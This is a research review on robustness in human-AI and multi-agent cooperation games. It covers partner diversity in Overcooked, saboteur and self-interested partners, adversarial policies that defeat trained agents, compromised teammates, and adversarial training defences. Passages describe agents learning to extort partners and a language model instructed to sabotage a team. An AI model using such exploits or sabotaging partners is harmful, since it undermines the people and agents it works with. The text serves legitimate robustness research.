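In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all the training partners Fictitious Co-Play produced in Overcooked fetched onions, so the agent trained with them never learned to do it. That agent scored zero with the hardest of several scripted partners. PopGen uses a language model to describe different ways of playing and turn each description into a program, and a new agent trains with these programs. The new agent averaged 31 points with its hardest partner (standard deviation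 45 over five runs), compared with 11 for the best older method. When the population had only one or two strategies, every agent failed completely with at least one partner. The scripted partners may be more rigid than people, who can switch jobs when nobody is bringing onions.

Language models can also write the cooperative agent. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models a description of the game and two hours to write a program to play it. Each model could test its program only with a copy of that program. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs in six OvercookedV2 kitchens. Average scores ranged from 137 to 211 for programs by GPT-6 Astra and from 130 to 218 for those by Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 1 to 46 for Fictitious Co-Play. Some programs detect when a partner departs from an established routine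 and adapt to form a new one.

This comparison partly measures how well each method can play, since Fictitious Co-Play earned only 22 to 95 points in these kitchens even in self-play. Programs written by different models also worked well together, but this may be because the models share ideas about sensible play from their training data. Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people. Their closest test was in Hanabi, with bots trained on records of human games. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.3 with these bots, about the same as the best earlier method's 19.7. A neural network that learned partly by imitating GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 21.8.

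Another approach is to vary the game instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that an agent can learn general cooperative skills by practising with a single partner in many environments. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment in 2019. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of variety in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a population of partners in many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with frozen copies of those partners in equally varied kitchens.

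In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, this agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods, even though it had never seen those kitchens and Fictitious Co-Play had trained in them. Participants also rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating. In 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen, the agents trained in a single kitchen failed. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that an agent trained with varied, imperfect partners collided with people less often in a study with 40 participants.

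Zhang and colleagues trained an agent to predict what will happen next in the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. The researchers could estimate from the network's internal activity whether an artificial partner came from early or late in training, and the estimate improved as the game went on. The agent put its onion in the nearest pot when it had a well-trained partner, relying on the partner to add another, but with a poorly trained partner it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the network captures a partner's general level of skill rather than what that particular partner intends to do. The Atari helpers had most trouble with partners of ordinary skill who played in an unusual style, so this method may not solve their main problem.

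## Unhelpful partners: mistakes, self-interest and sabotage

Almost all the partners described so far aimed for a high joint score, even when they played badly or oddly. Other partners lower the score because they profit from doing so, or because a low score is their goal. A response that works with one kind of partner can make things worse with another.

### Kinds of unhelpful partner

When a partner is unhelpful, the partner's goal and the helper's possible responses matter most to the helper.

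| Partner | What it aims at | What the helper can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | A high joint score, though it plays badly throughout | The situations the partner gets into, but not its skill |
| Lapsing | A high joint score, except for a while | How much damage the lapse does |
| Self-interested | A high score for itself | Whether harming the pair pays |
| Saboteur | A low joint score, or the helper's failure | How much the pair earns before the damage is done |

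Only the saboteur is adversarial. A self-interested partner may do as much damage, but it stops when the damage no longer raises its own score. If a researcher restored the 200-point bonus in Space Invaders, such a partner might leave the helper in the path of a bomb to collect the bonus, then protect the helper a moment later if that scored more points.

Research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners has mostly ignored self-interest. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of this work gives all players the same reward, whereas people usually pursue different goals that only partly overlap. When goals differ in this way, an agent shouldn't assume that everyone it meets is a potential collaborator.

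A helper also has to work out which kind of partner it has. A single screen may not show even a simple lapse. In the Overcooked tests by Knott and colleagues, for example, an agent can notice that its partner has left the keyboard only if it remembers what happened earlier.

Telling a clumsy partner from a saboteur can take longer than the game lasts. Suppose one partner in a hundred is a saboteur and the rest are clumsy. In any ten seconds, a clumsy partner flies into a bomb 20 percent of the time and a saboteur 90 percent of the time. If the partner takes a hit in the first ten seconds, the chance that it is a saboteur rises to about 4 percent. A hit in the next ten seconds raises it to 17 percent, and a third to 48 percent. But the third hit takes the last shared life, so the game ends before the helper can be even 50 percent sure that its partner is a saboteur.

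### People who behaved unexpectedly

In the Atari study, Tylkin and colleagues came closest to testing unhelpful partners in games where they sometimes moved a participant's ship to a random position or asked the participant to behave unexpectedly. The participants played with two helpers, H(S2) and a "random-start helper" that had also trained with S2, but from random starting positions. The conference poster has a table of the scores but no conclusion about them.

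The two disturbances test different abilities. Moving a ship changes the situation but not the partner's goal. Random starts are useful practice for this because the helper has seen its partner's ship in many places, but they are imperfect practice because a mid-game jump happens when some of the aliens are gone and bombs are already falling.

Asking a person to do something unexpected changes how the partner plays. Random starts do little to prepare the helper for this, because S2 follows the same policy wherever it begins. If the random-start helper did better than H(S2) after the jumps but no better with the odd behaviour, it would have learned to handle unfamiliar positions but not unfamiliar partners. Seeing this difference would require separate results for the two disturbances rather than a single average.

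To measure robustness, we would also need each helper's score with people in undisturbed games. H(S2) averaged 1,547 points in those games, but the 2021 paper doesn't report a score for the random-start helper. Without that score, a high score in the disturbed games could mean either that the random-start helper resists disturbance well or that it is a better player in general.

These games did not test the helper with adversarial partners. The jumps were random, and a participant who follows an odd instruction for a while is a lapsing partner with no reason of their own to make the helper fail. Tylkin and colleagues describe their focus as robustness to "misspecifications of partner agents", meaning partners who differ from the one the helper was trained to expect.

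Random disturbances are also an inefficient way to find a helper's weaknesses. Suppose a helper fails badly whenever its partner's ship is in one place out of 200. A hundred random jumps have only a 39 percent chance of putting the ship there at least once, while a saboteur who knew about the weakness could go there in every game.

The full title of Tylkin's dissertation mentions "Robustness to Adversarial Attacks", but its abstract links deliberate attack to a separate study of elections, in which the attacker is a vote buyer with a limited budget. The election authority hands out decoy ballots, which it does not count. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* explains that the buyer can't distinguish these from real ballots, so the buyer wastes money on them. This defence does not carry over to Space Invaders, because it relies on each attack using up something the attacker needs.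 A saboteur who flies into a bomb loses only a shared life, and losing shared lives is its goal.

### Self-interest in Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues had already studied self-interest in another Atari game, Pong, in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They trained two agents at the same time, each with its own network and reward. A player who let the ball past always lost 1 point. The player who scored received ρ points, and the researchers varied ρ from 1 to −1.

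At ρ = 1 this is ordinary competitive Pong. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out of play, so they have the same interest in keeping it in. After training, each pair played ten games, with these average results:

| Reward for scoring, ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
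| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents hit the ball at sharp angles, which made it bounce off the walls. The cooperative agents passed it straight across, and sometimes kept the rally going indefinitely by both moving to the upper edge of the screen. The agents occasionally made random moves, which did less harm at the edge because a paddle there could move in only one direction. Only some rallies reached this stable pattern, which is why the averages for the last two rows have standard deviations of more than 500 hits.

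The row for ρ = −0.5 is the most useful for understanding self-interest. Both agents lose reward whenever either scores, so they would do best by keeping the ball in play forever. But an agent that expects the rally to end soon would rather score and lose 0.5 than concede and lose 1. Each therefore has a reason to end the rally by scoring, and despite their shared interest in long rallies, rallies averaged about six hits.

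When scoring brought no reward or a penalty, the agents also learned to avoid playing by not serving. The ball then returned to play only when one of them happened to press the serve button in a random move, after about 400 frames.

In the journal version, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong for every ρ. Long rallies again appeared at ρ = −0.75. They also found that competitive agents trained with another learner beat agents trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average of 21 to 2. The agents trained against the built-in opponent had learned to exploit a weakness in it, and their strategy was of little use against other opponents. A helper that trains with one frozen partner could similarly learn a strategy that works poorly with other partners.

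In the Pong experiments described in Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, both agents always had the same reward scheme. The article leaves open what happens if one agent competes while the other collaborates. A helper with a selfish partner is in this position. It can't change the partner's reward scheme, so it has to change what selfish play leads to.

### Conditional cooperation, step by step

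Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that does this. In their version of Pong, the player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Each score lowers the pair's combined total by 1, so together they do best if nobody scores, although each player has an incentive to score.

Their agent extends tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns a player more in that round, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous choice. In Pong, however, there is no single action for defecting, and a player may defect through a long series of ordinary movements.

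Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore judge a move by what the partner gains from it. Their agent first learns two policies through self-play. It trains the cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and the selfish policy on each player's own reward. In a game, it then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's moves, it checks what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If the moves match, the debit D for that move is zero.
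3. If they differ, it simulates how the game might continue, many times over. Half of the simulations start with the partner's real move and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. D is the difference in the partner's average reward.
4. It adds D to a running total W. As long as W stays below a threshold T, it continues to cooperate.
5. When W passes T, it calculates a number of turns, k, such that k turns of selfish play would cost the partner more than αW, where α is greater than 1.
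6. It plays selfishly for k turns, resets W to zero and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

For example, suppose T is 2, α is 1.5, and each selfish move gains the partner 0.5. After five selfish moves W is 2.5, which is above the threshold, so the partner has to lose more than 3.75. If the partner loses 0.25 each turn the agent plays selfishly, the agent does so for 16 turns. The partner gains 2.5 and loses 4, so it would have been better off cooperating.

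A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own simulations, but also lets the partner take more before the agent responds. A higher α deters the partner more strongly but makes a mistaken punishment more harmful.

In the Pong experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with three simpler ones, averaging 1,000 games for each pairing:

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Change from playing selfishly, against a selfish partner | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of playing selfishly |
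|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always selfish | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Selfish forever after one unexpected move | −7 | 0 | −18 |
| Conditional cooperation | −2 | −1 | +2.5 |

Only conditional cooperation made cooperating the better choice for the partner, and the agent using it lost just 1 point against a selfish partner. The agent that permanently stopped cooperating after a defection did about as badly as the selfish agent, because it counted any departure from its own cooperative policy as a defection. It would immediately stop cooperating with a partner whose style was unusual but equally cooperative. The conditional agent would keep cooperating with such a partner, because the partner gains nothing extra and the debit stays near zero.

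In a game where players collect coins and can take each other's, a selfish learner that trained with the conditional agent learned to cooperate, and both scored more points than when the learner trained with a selfish agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same in Pong, but the learning algorithm was too unstable. Their Atari results therefore show that a selfish partner would benefit from cooperating, but not that it would discover this by itself.

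Current language models sometimes behave similarly without this machinery. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played a repeated game over profits. When the researchers made one agent's opponent defect, the agent retaliated in the same round, then cooperated again after the opponent backed down.

### Why deterrence fails against a saboteur

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided that in every state

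V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both play selfishly) > d* / δ

Here V₂ is the partner's expected total reward, d* is the most it could gain from a single uncooperative move, and δ is the discount factor. The partner must lose more from a breakdown of cooperation than it can gain from one betrayal. A saboteur wants the pair to score little, so it prefers the breakdown, and the agent's selfish turns give it what it wants. The left side is then negative, and no length of punishment can satisfy the condition.

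In a game with a joint score, the method would not detect the sabotage. The agent calculates the debit from the partner's reward, which is now the joint score, and the cooperative policy already earns the highest possible joint score. No move by the partner can improve on it, so the debit is never positive. A partner who flies into a bomb on purpose gets a negative debit, just like a beginner who does so by accident. The agent could count its own losses instead, but it would then punish the beginner as well.

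Punishing a partner by withholding help also hurts the helper in a joint-score game, because they share any points lost. In the Pong game, by contrast, selfish play may hurt the partner while earning the agent points. Suppose a partner in a joint-score game has a private reason to misbehave and is losing the pair 300 points a minute, with four minutes left to play. Withholding help for half a minute would lose them another 240 points. If the partner then behaved well for the rest of the game, this could save up to 1,200 points, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above 20 percent. That chance is zero with a saboteur and close to zero with an unskilled partner, which is already playing as well as it can.

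*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) illustrates the drawbacks of punishment in groups of language-model agents. The agents decide how much to contribute to a common good, under leaders who can punish them. Adding one adversary that followed a fixed script reduced the group's welfare by more than the contribution it failed to make. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, leaders punished more, and the ordinary members they punished contributed more afterwards. But this did not consistently preserve the group's welfare, and punishment could not change the scripted adversary's behavior.

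Larger teams are better protected against sabotage than pairs. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The team's performance hardly suffered, probably because discussion pulled the final ranking towards the majority view. The same tendency kept teams from making full use of an expert. A two-player game has no majority to outweigh the saboteur, who also controls half of the ships.

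### Partners who exploit a helper's willingness to adapt

A helper can try to find out during the game what kind of partner it has. In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) develop a helper that infers its user's type from the user's actions and adjusts its policy. They prove that a helper that can't adapt may do arbitrarily badly with new users. Adapting to the user is good for both sides in their cooperative gathering game, but it can also be a weakness when the partner is self-interested.

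Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple player with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so some simple players were generous and others hostile. The agents did not know whom they were facing and had to infer it from the moves so far.

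The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them at the start whom they were playing or removed the simple players from training. Apparently, the agents learned to cooperate only when they had to work out their opponent's strategy.

The researchers then examined how the cooperation arises. They trained an agent only with the simple players, and it learned to recognise each one and switch to the best response within a game. They then froze this agent's network, which could still respond to moves within a game, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, playing so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the reward. When two extortionate agents trained together, their attempts to extort each other pushed both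 towards cooperation.

A self-interested partner can exploit a helper that adapts to it. Imagine a version of Space Invaders with separate scores and shared lives, in which the partner flies recklessly unless the helper leaves it the 100-point ships at the top of the screen. If the helper would lose 300 points from the lost lives but only 200 in total from giving up the ships, its best response is to give in, and a partner that has learned this can demand the same in the next game. A helper with a fixed policy wouldn't give in, but it also couldn't adjust to a partner that had merely stopped paying attention.

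The 2026 result depends on both agents having their own rewards and something to gain from an agreement. An extortionist wants its victim to keep scoring so that it can take a share, but a saboteur does not want a share. The same pressure would therefore not lead a saboteur and its partner to cooperate.

### Guaranteed score and regret

If a helper can't deter a saboteur, a developer may still want it to lose as little as possible. There are two common ways to measure this. The guaranteed score is the highest joint score that a helper can secure whatever its partner does:

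guaranteed score = the maximum over helpers h of (the minimum over partners p of J(h, p))

Regret compares a helper with the best that any helper could have done with the same partner:

regret(h, p) = (the maximum over helpers h′ of J(h′, p)) − J(h, p)

In an invented example, a specialist has trained for one ordinary partner, and a cautious helper has learned to rely less on its partner. A saboteur partner ends every game within about twenty seconds by flying into bombs, so even a perfect helper could score only 320 points with it.

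| Partner | Best possible score | Specialist's score | Specialist's regret | Cautious helper's score | Cautious helper's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 1,900 | 500 |
| Lapsing | 1,600 | 900 | 700 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Saboteur | 320 | 300 | 20 | 310 | 10 |

Both helpers score lowest with the saboteur. The cautious helper gets 310 points and the other gets 300, so the cautious helper is better when judged by lowest score. Its scores with the other partners don't affect this comparison, though it gets 500 points less than the other helper with the ordinary partner and 600 more with the lapsing one. If these were the only possible partners, no helper could guarantee a score above 320, so both are already close to the limit.

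Games with the saboteur are the least useful for comparing the helpers because the helpers can influence so little. Games with the lapsing partner are the most useful, since the specialist earns only 56 percent of what was possible and the cautious helper earns 94 percent. This difference is also far easier to measure. If scores with the saboteur had a standard deviation of 100 points, each helper would have to play about 800 games for a 10-point difference to equal two standard errors. With the lapsing partner, six games each would be enough for the 600-point difference, even if the standard deviation were 500.

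A developer who wanted to minimize the largest regret would choose the cautious helper, whose largest regret is 500, compared with 700 for the specialist. But if saboteurs are too rare to matter, the cautious helper does better on average only when more than about 45 percent of partners are lapsing.

The Space Invaders scores give a rough estimate of regret if we treat each partner's on-target helper as the best possible one. The regret of H(S2) is 52 points with S3, 114 with S1, 705 with S2-close and 827 with S2-distant. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because better helpers than the trained ones may exist. H(S2) had its lowest score with S2-close, but its highest estimated regret with S2-distant.

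A low score is especially uninformative when the partner can end the game by itself. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes this in a simple game where the episode stops as soon as any player leaves the playing area. An agent trained to score badly with unfamiliar partners can get a very low score by walking out, without developing a style that is hard to cooperate with. A saboteur in Space Invaders can do much the same by using up the three shared lives.

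Other saboteurs can expose a weakness that better training could remove. Suppose one has learned that the specialist always dodges to the left, and blocks that side whenever a bomb falls. The specialist scores 300 with this partner, as before, but the cautious helper scores 1,400 with it, so the specialist's regret is now at least 1,100 points. Someone has to find such a partner first, and random jumps or odd instructions are unlikely to produce one.

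## Partners trained to cause failure, and training against them

Random disturbances rarely expose a helper's weaknesses, but a learning algorithm can search for them. As in training a Helper-AI, a researcher freezes one agent's policy and trains a second agent beside it, but rewards the second agent when the first does badly. Researchers call the second agent's policy an adversarial policy and the frozen agent its victim. The second agent can only act in the game, as any other player could. It can't change the victim's network or directly edit the image the victim sees.

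### Adversarial policies in competitive games

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat published agents in two-player games between simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3 percent as long, and earned a reward only at the end of a game, for winning.

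In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 percent of games, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78 percent. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

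A trained network chooses good actions in situations that resemble its training. The runner had practised against blockers that stood up and moved about, so it had not learned how to respond to one lying twisted on the floor. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found very different patterns in games against the adversary than in games against normal opponents.

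Unfamiliar behavior alone was usually not enough to win. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, were also unlike anything in the runner's training, but they won less than 1 percent of these games. In a penalty shoot-out, they won 30 to 50 percent. An attacker generally has to find the particular unfamiliar situations in which the victim responds badly.

The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where a player loses by falling over, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two other victims, the attacker won only 62 and 45 percent of games, less often than a normal opponent did. Four-legged robots were much harder to attack than humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because four-legged robots have fewer joints, so the attacker controls less of what the victim observes.

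### One compromised teammate

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues applied the idea to cooperative teams in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They took control of one member of a trained team while the others kept their policies fixed. In the first task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. In the second, two agents had to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks was the target. In the third, three marines fought three enemies in the strategy game StarCraft II.

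The researchers compared four attacks. The first replaced one team member's actions at random moments. The second, a timed attack, did so only when the member's own policy strongly preferred one action, which suggests that the choice mattered. The third predicted how the teammates would react and chose the actions that would change their reactions most. The fourth used a policy trained to minimise the team's reward.

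The timed attack reduced the team's reward by 33 percent in the landmark task, about 86 percent in the hiding task and up to 89.6 percent in StarCraft. The StarCraft marines won 95.5 percent of their battles without interference. When the attacker knew the agents' policies and changed one marine's actions a quarter of the time, the marines won 32 percent of battles under the random attack and 18 percent under the timed one. They won none when the attacker changed all of that marine's actions.

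These figures combine two kinds of harm, because a compromised marine stops contributing and may also mislead the others. Two marines would probably lose most battles against three even without being misled, and in most of the attacks the compromised marine kept away until its teammates were dead. A comparison with a marine that did nothing would have separated the two effects.

In the landmark task, the intact team kept an average of 1.61 landmarks occupied. If each agent contributed equally, two agents would keep about 1.07 occupied. With the third agent compromised throughout, the team occupied only 0.49 to 0.69, depending on the attack and on what the attacker knew, so the other two probably did worse as well. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. However,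 random actions did about as much damage as the planned attacks, so unfamiliar behaviour may have been enough to disrupt the team in this task.

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that older methods for making teams robust often struggle against coordinated attacks on several members at once. They train teams against such an attack to strengthen collaboration across the whole group. The language-model teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* coped much better with a saboteur, but they could discard a bad suggestion during discussion, whereas a team in battle can't recover a marine it has lost.

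### What carries over to a two-player helper

The attack needs only a frozen victim and many games, so a researcher could easily use it on an Atari helper. A frozen H(S2) would control one ship while a new agent learned to steer the other, with the negative of the joint score as its reward. The new agent might find positions or movements that make H(S2) play badly. But it would control only a small part of the screen, mainly its own ship and shots, so H(S2) might be as hard to confuse as the four-legged robots.

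The attacker could also do something much simpler and fly into three bombs. A partner trained to lower a joint score is rewarded for giving up, whereas a blocker that gives up loses the game. Gleave and colleagues studied only competitive games because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in collaborative ones. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, expect agents trained in games with shared gains to be easier to exploit, because they may have learned to rely on others.

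Blinding the helper, by erasing the partner's ship from the picture it receives, would help to distinguish confusion from simple sabotage. If the helper scored more with the attacker when blinded, the attacker must have been misleading it; otherwise, the attacker was probably just wasting lives. Tylkin and colleagues ran neither the attack nor the blinded comparison, so their results don't show how easily a trained partner could confuse their helpers.

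### The argument for training against an adversary

If an attacker can find a helper's weak points, a developer can use the attacker as a training partner. The argument that this makes a helper robust has four premises:

1. The adversary finds failures that matter, because the helper could meet similar partners in use.
2. The helper could do better in those situations.
3. What it learns extends to new partners, including new adversaries.
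4. It helps ordinary partners as much as before.
5. Training against an adversary therefore makes the helper robust at no cost to its usefulness.

In a cooperative game, an adversary that minimises the score undermines the first two premises. If the partner in the two-sides game can also walk away, which earns the pair nothing, the adversary will always do so. The helper then gets zero whichever side it takes, so it has nothing to learn. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game, where victims trained in seven different ways all scored zero against a score-minimising adversary that refused to collect any coins.

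To solve this, they require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. They enforce this by training a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with the manipulator, while the manipulator adjusts its own play so that the policy the adversary learns scores poorly with the victim. In Overcooked, this method found an adversary that scored 4.6 with a victim that scored 240 with a copy of itself. The victim relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the adversary moved counterclockwise. A person might easily do the same, so this failure matters, and further training could correct it.

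The same rule works in the two-sides game. Walking away is never a best response, so the adversary can't do it. It can still take the right side, since that is the best response to a player on the left. A helper that always takes the right side then earns only 4. A helper that learns to choose a side at random earns an average of 7 whichever side the partner takes.

However, a helper that randomises to get this guarantee earns less with the novice, who goes left 80 percent of the time. It earns 7, while the original helper earned 8.8. The fourth premise therefore fails here unless the helper can remember what its partner has done and adjust.

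Gleave and colleagues tested the last two premises by training the runner further against the adversarial blocker. The blocker's win rate fell from 87 percent to around 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. When they trained the runner against both kinds of blocker, it remained robust to the first adversary, and the normal blocker won 57 percent of games instead of 48.

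The defence did not work against new adversaries. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new blockers won at least as often as the first had. They had to change their method, and now tripped the runner by lying in its path. Gleave and colleagues see this as a sign that the training protected the runner against confusion but not against obstruction.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence for the third premise. It studies teams of six agents in which some members may grab more than their share. After each team finished training, the researchers trained a new exploiter against it and measured how badly the exploiter could take advantage of the team. Teams that had trained against a learning exploiter scored about 1.2 to 1.5 (lower is better), compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for teams trained against a fixed one. Training against several learning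 exploiters instead of one made no difference.

These exploiters benefited from taking a larger share of what the team produced, so the team could protect itself by making that less rewarding. This defense would not deter a saboteur. The worst case in that study was a single free-rider, because several free-riders left less for each other to take. In a two-player game, an exploiter with a cooperative partner never has to compete with other exploiters.

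### Training with antagonists inside the team

*Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) introduces RADAR, a defence for teams in which any member might fail. Each position in the team has a protagonist policy, which works for the team, and an antagonist policy, which receives the negative of the protagonists' reward. Before each phase of training, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and fills that share of the positions with antagonists. It then runs ten games and updates either the protagonists or the antagonists, alternating between them. The protagonists therefore practise with varying numbers of hostile teammates.

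A shared reward doesn't show which protagonist earned it. RADAR learns a separate value Qᵢ for each protagonist i, which depends on what that agent has observed and done, and fits the sum of these values to the team's result:

Q₁ + Q₂ + … ≈ (number of protagonists / team size) × total discounted reward

The fraction keeps games with many protagonists from dominating the training. Without this shared calculation, the agents generally did worse.

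Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in a predator-prey game with four or eight agents and in a simulated factory with four or sixteen. Across a range of unfamiliar teammates, RADAR's worst score was clearly better than the other methods' worst scores in three of the four settings. In the other, the four-agent predator-prey game, several ordinary cooperative methods did about as well. When the unfamiliar teammates were cooperative, RADAR was only slightly worse than those methods in three settings, and it was best in the sixteen-agent factory.

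The evidence that RADAR protects against new adversaries is weaker. The hostile teammates in the tests came from separate training runs, but those runs also used RADAR. Phan and colleagues did not train new antagonists against the finished teams, which is the test that the retrained runner failed.

RADAR also has a problem in two-player games. When Phan and colleagues always left just one protagonist in the team, the protagonist improved quickly at first and then got worse, because the antagonists learned to stall it. In the factory, for example, they can block the entrance. A helper with a hostile partner is always the only protagonist. RADAR also rounds the number of antagonists up, so a team of two would almost never have two protagonists, and a developer would have to add cooperative partners to the training deliberately.

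### Training against a population of adversaries

Czempin and Gleave suspected that the retrained runner was still vulnerable because it had trained against too few adversaries. Their defence trains one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that start from different random networks. The algorithm alternates between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Like Fictitious Co-Play, this method uses many partners, but here they are trained to beat the protagonist and keep adapting to it.

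In Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam, the researchers trained protagonists against 20 to 80 opponents. They then trained new adversaries against the finished agents. An agent trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to an adversary that had trained, on average, for fewer than 15 million. Training a winning adversary generally took longer when the population was larger, and almost twice as long with 80 opponents, but the new adversaries still won eventually.

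The defence takes a lot of computation because every opponent trains for as many steps as the protagonist. With n opponents, it takes n + 1 times as much computation as training the protagonist alone, or 81 times as much with 80 opponents. Czempin and Gleave argue that this may be acceptable if the developer has more computing power than the attacker or can limit how often the attacker plays against the agent.

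The other game, Simple Push, needed far fewer opponents. One player tries to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. The usual attack failed until the researchers let the players exchange meaningless symbols. Adversaries learned to confuse their victims with these symbols, which the best policy would ignore. Training against two opponents was enough to make the victim much more robust, and using up to 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, a Space Invaders helper might need only a modest number of training partners, even though the game's screen contains thousands of pixels.

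Both games are zero-sum, so each opponent has to play well in some sense to lower the protagonist's score. In a joint-score game, 80 opponents rewarded for a low score could all learn to fly into bombs, and the helper would then train with 80 nearly identical partners.

### Searching for difficult but cooperative partners

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GOAT (Generative Online Adversarial Training), which avoids this problem by limiting which partners the adversary can produce. The researchers first created a varied population of cooperative Overcooked agents, recorded 100,000 games between them, and trained a generative model on the recordings. The model turns a list of numbers, z, into a partner with a particular style of play, and small changes to z usually produce similar partners.

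After this, the researchers froze the model. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The adversary receives a random z and changes it to z′.
2. The frozen model turns z′ into a partner.
3. The partner plays one game with a copy of itself and another with the helper.
4. The algorithm estimates regret as the score of the first game minus the score of the second.
5. The adversary learns to choose partners with higher regret, and the helper learns to reduce that regret.

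Both the frozen model and the regret are needed to prevent sabotage. If the adversary could change the partner's network, it could create a partner that opens with a secret signal, cooperates with a copy that answers correctly and blocks everyone else. The regret would be very high, but the helper would learn only the signal. Lauffer and colleagues observed similar sabotage in agents trained with an earlier method that had no frozen model. These agents earned 240 with their own partners but 1.25 with others, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner.

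The frozen model can't learn such a trick, but it can still produce useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for a low score, with the model frozen, it mostly chose partners from one small region, including one that stood still in a corner. An adversary rewarded for regret gains nothing by choosing such a partner, because the partner also scores nothing with a copy of itself and so has regret of zero or below. With this reward, the adversary moved from one group of partners to another during training, presumably as the helper learned to deal with each.

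In one study, 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent each round, in random order. The main comparison was between GOAT and GAMMA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of generative model but picks partners at random. The two methods did not differ significantly in one kitchen, but GOAT scored 38 percent higher in a more complex kitchen where players could make either onion or tomato soup. Since GAMMA has no adversary, this suggests that searching for difficult partners helped. The participants were trying to cooperate, so the study doesn't show how GOAT would do with hostile people. By design, GOAT also gets little practice with hostile partners.

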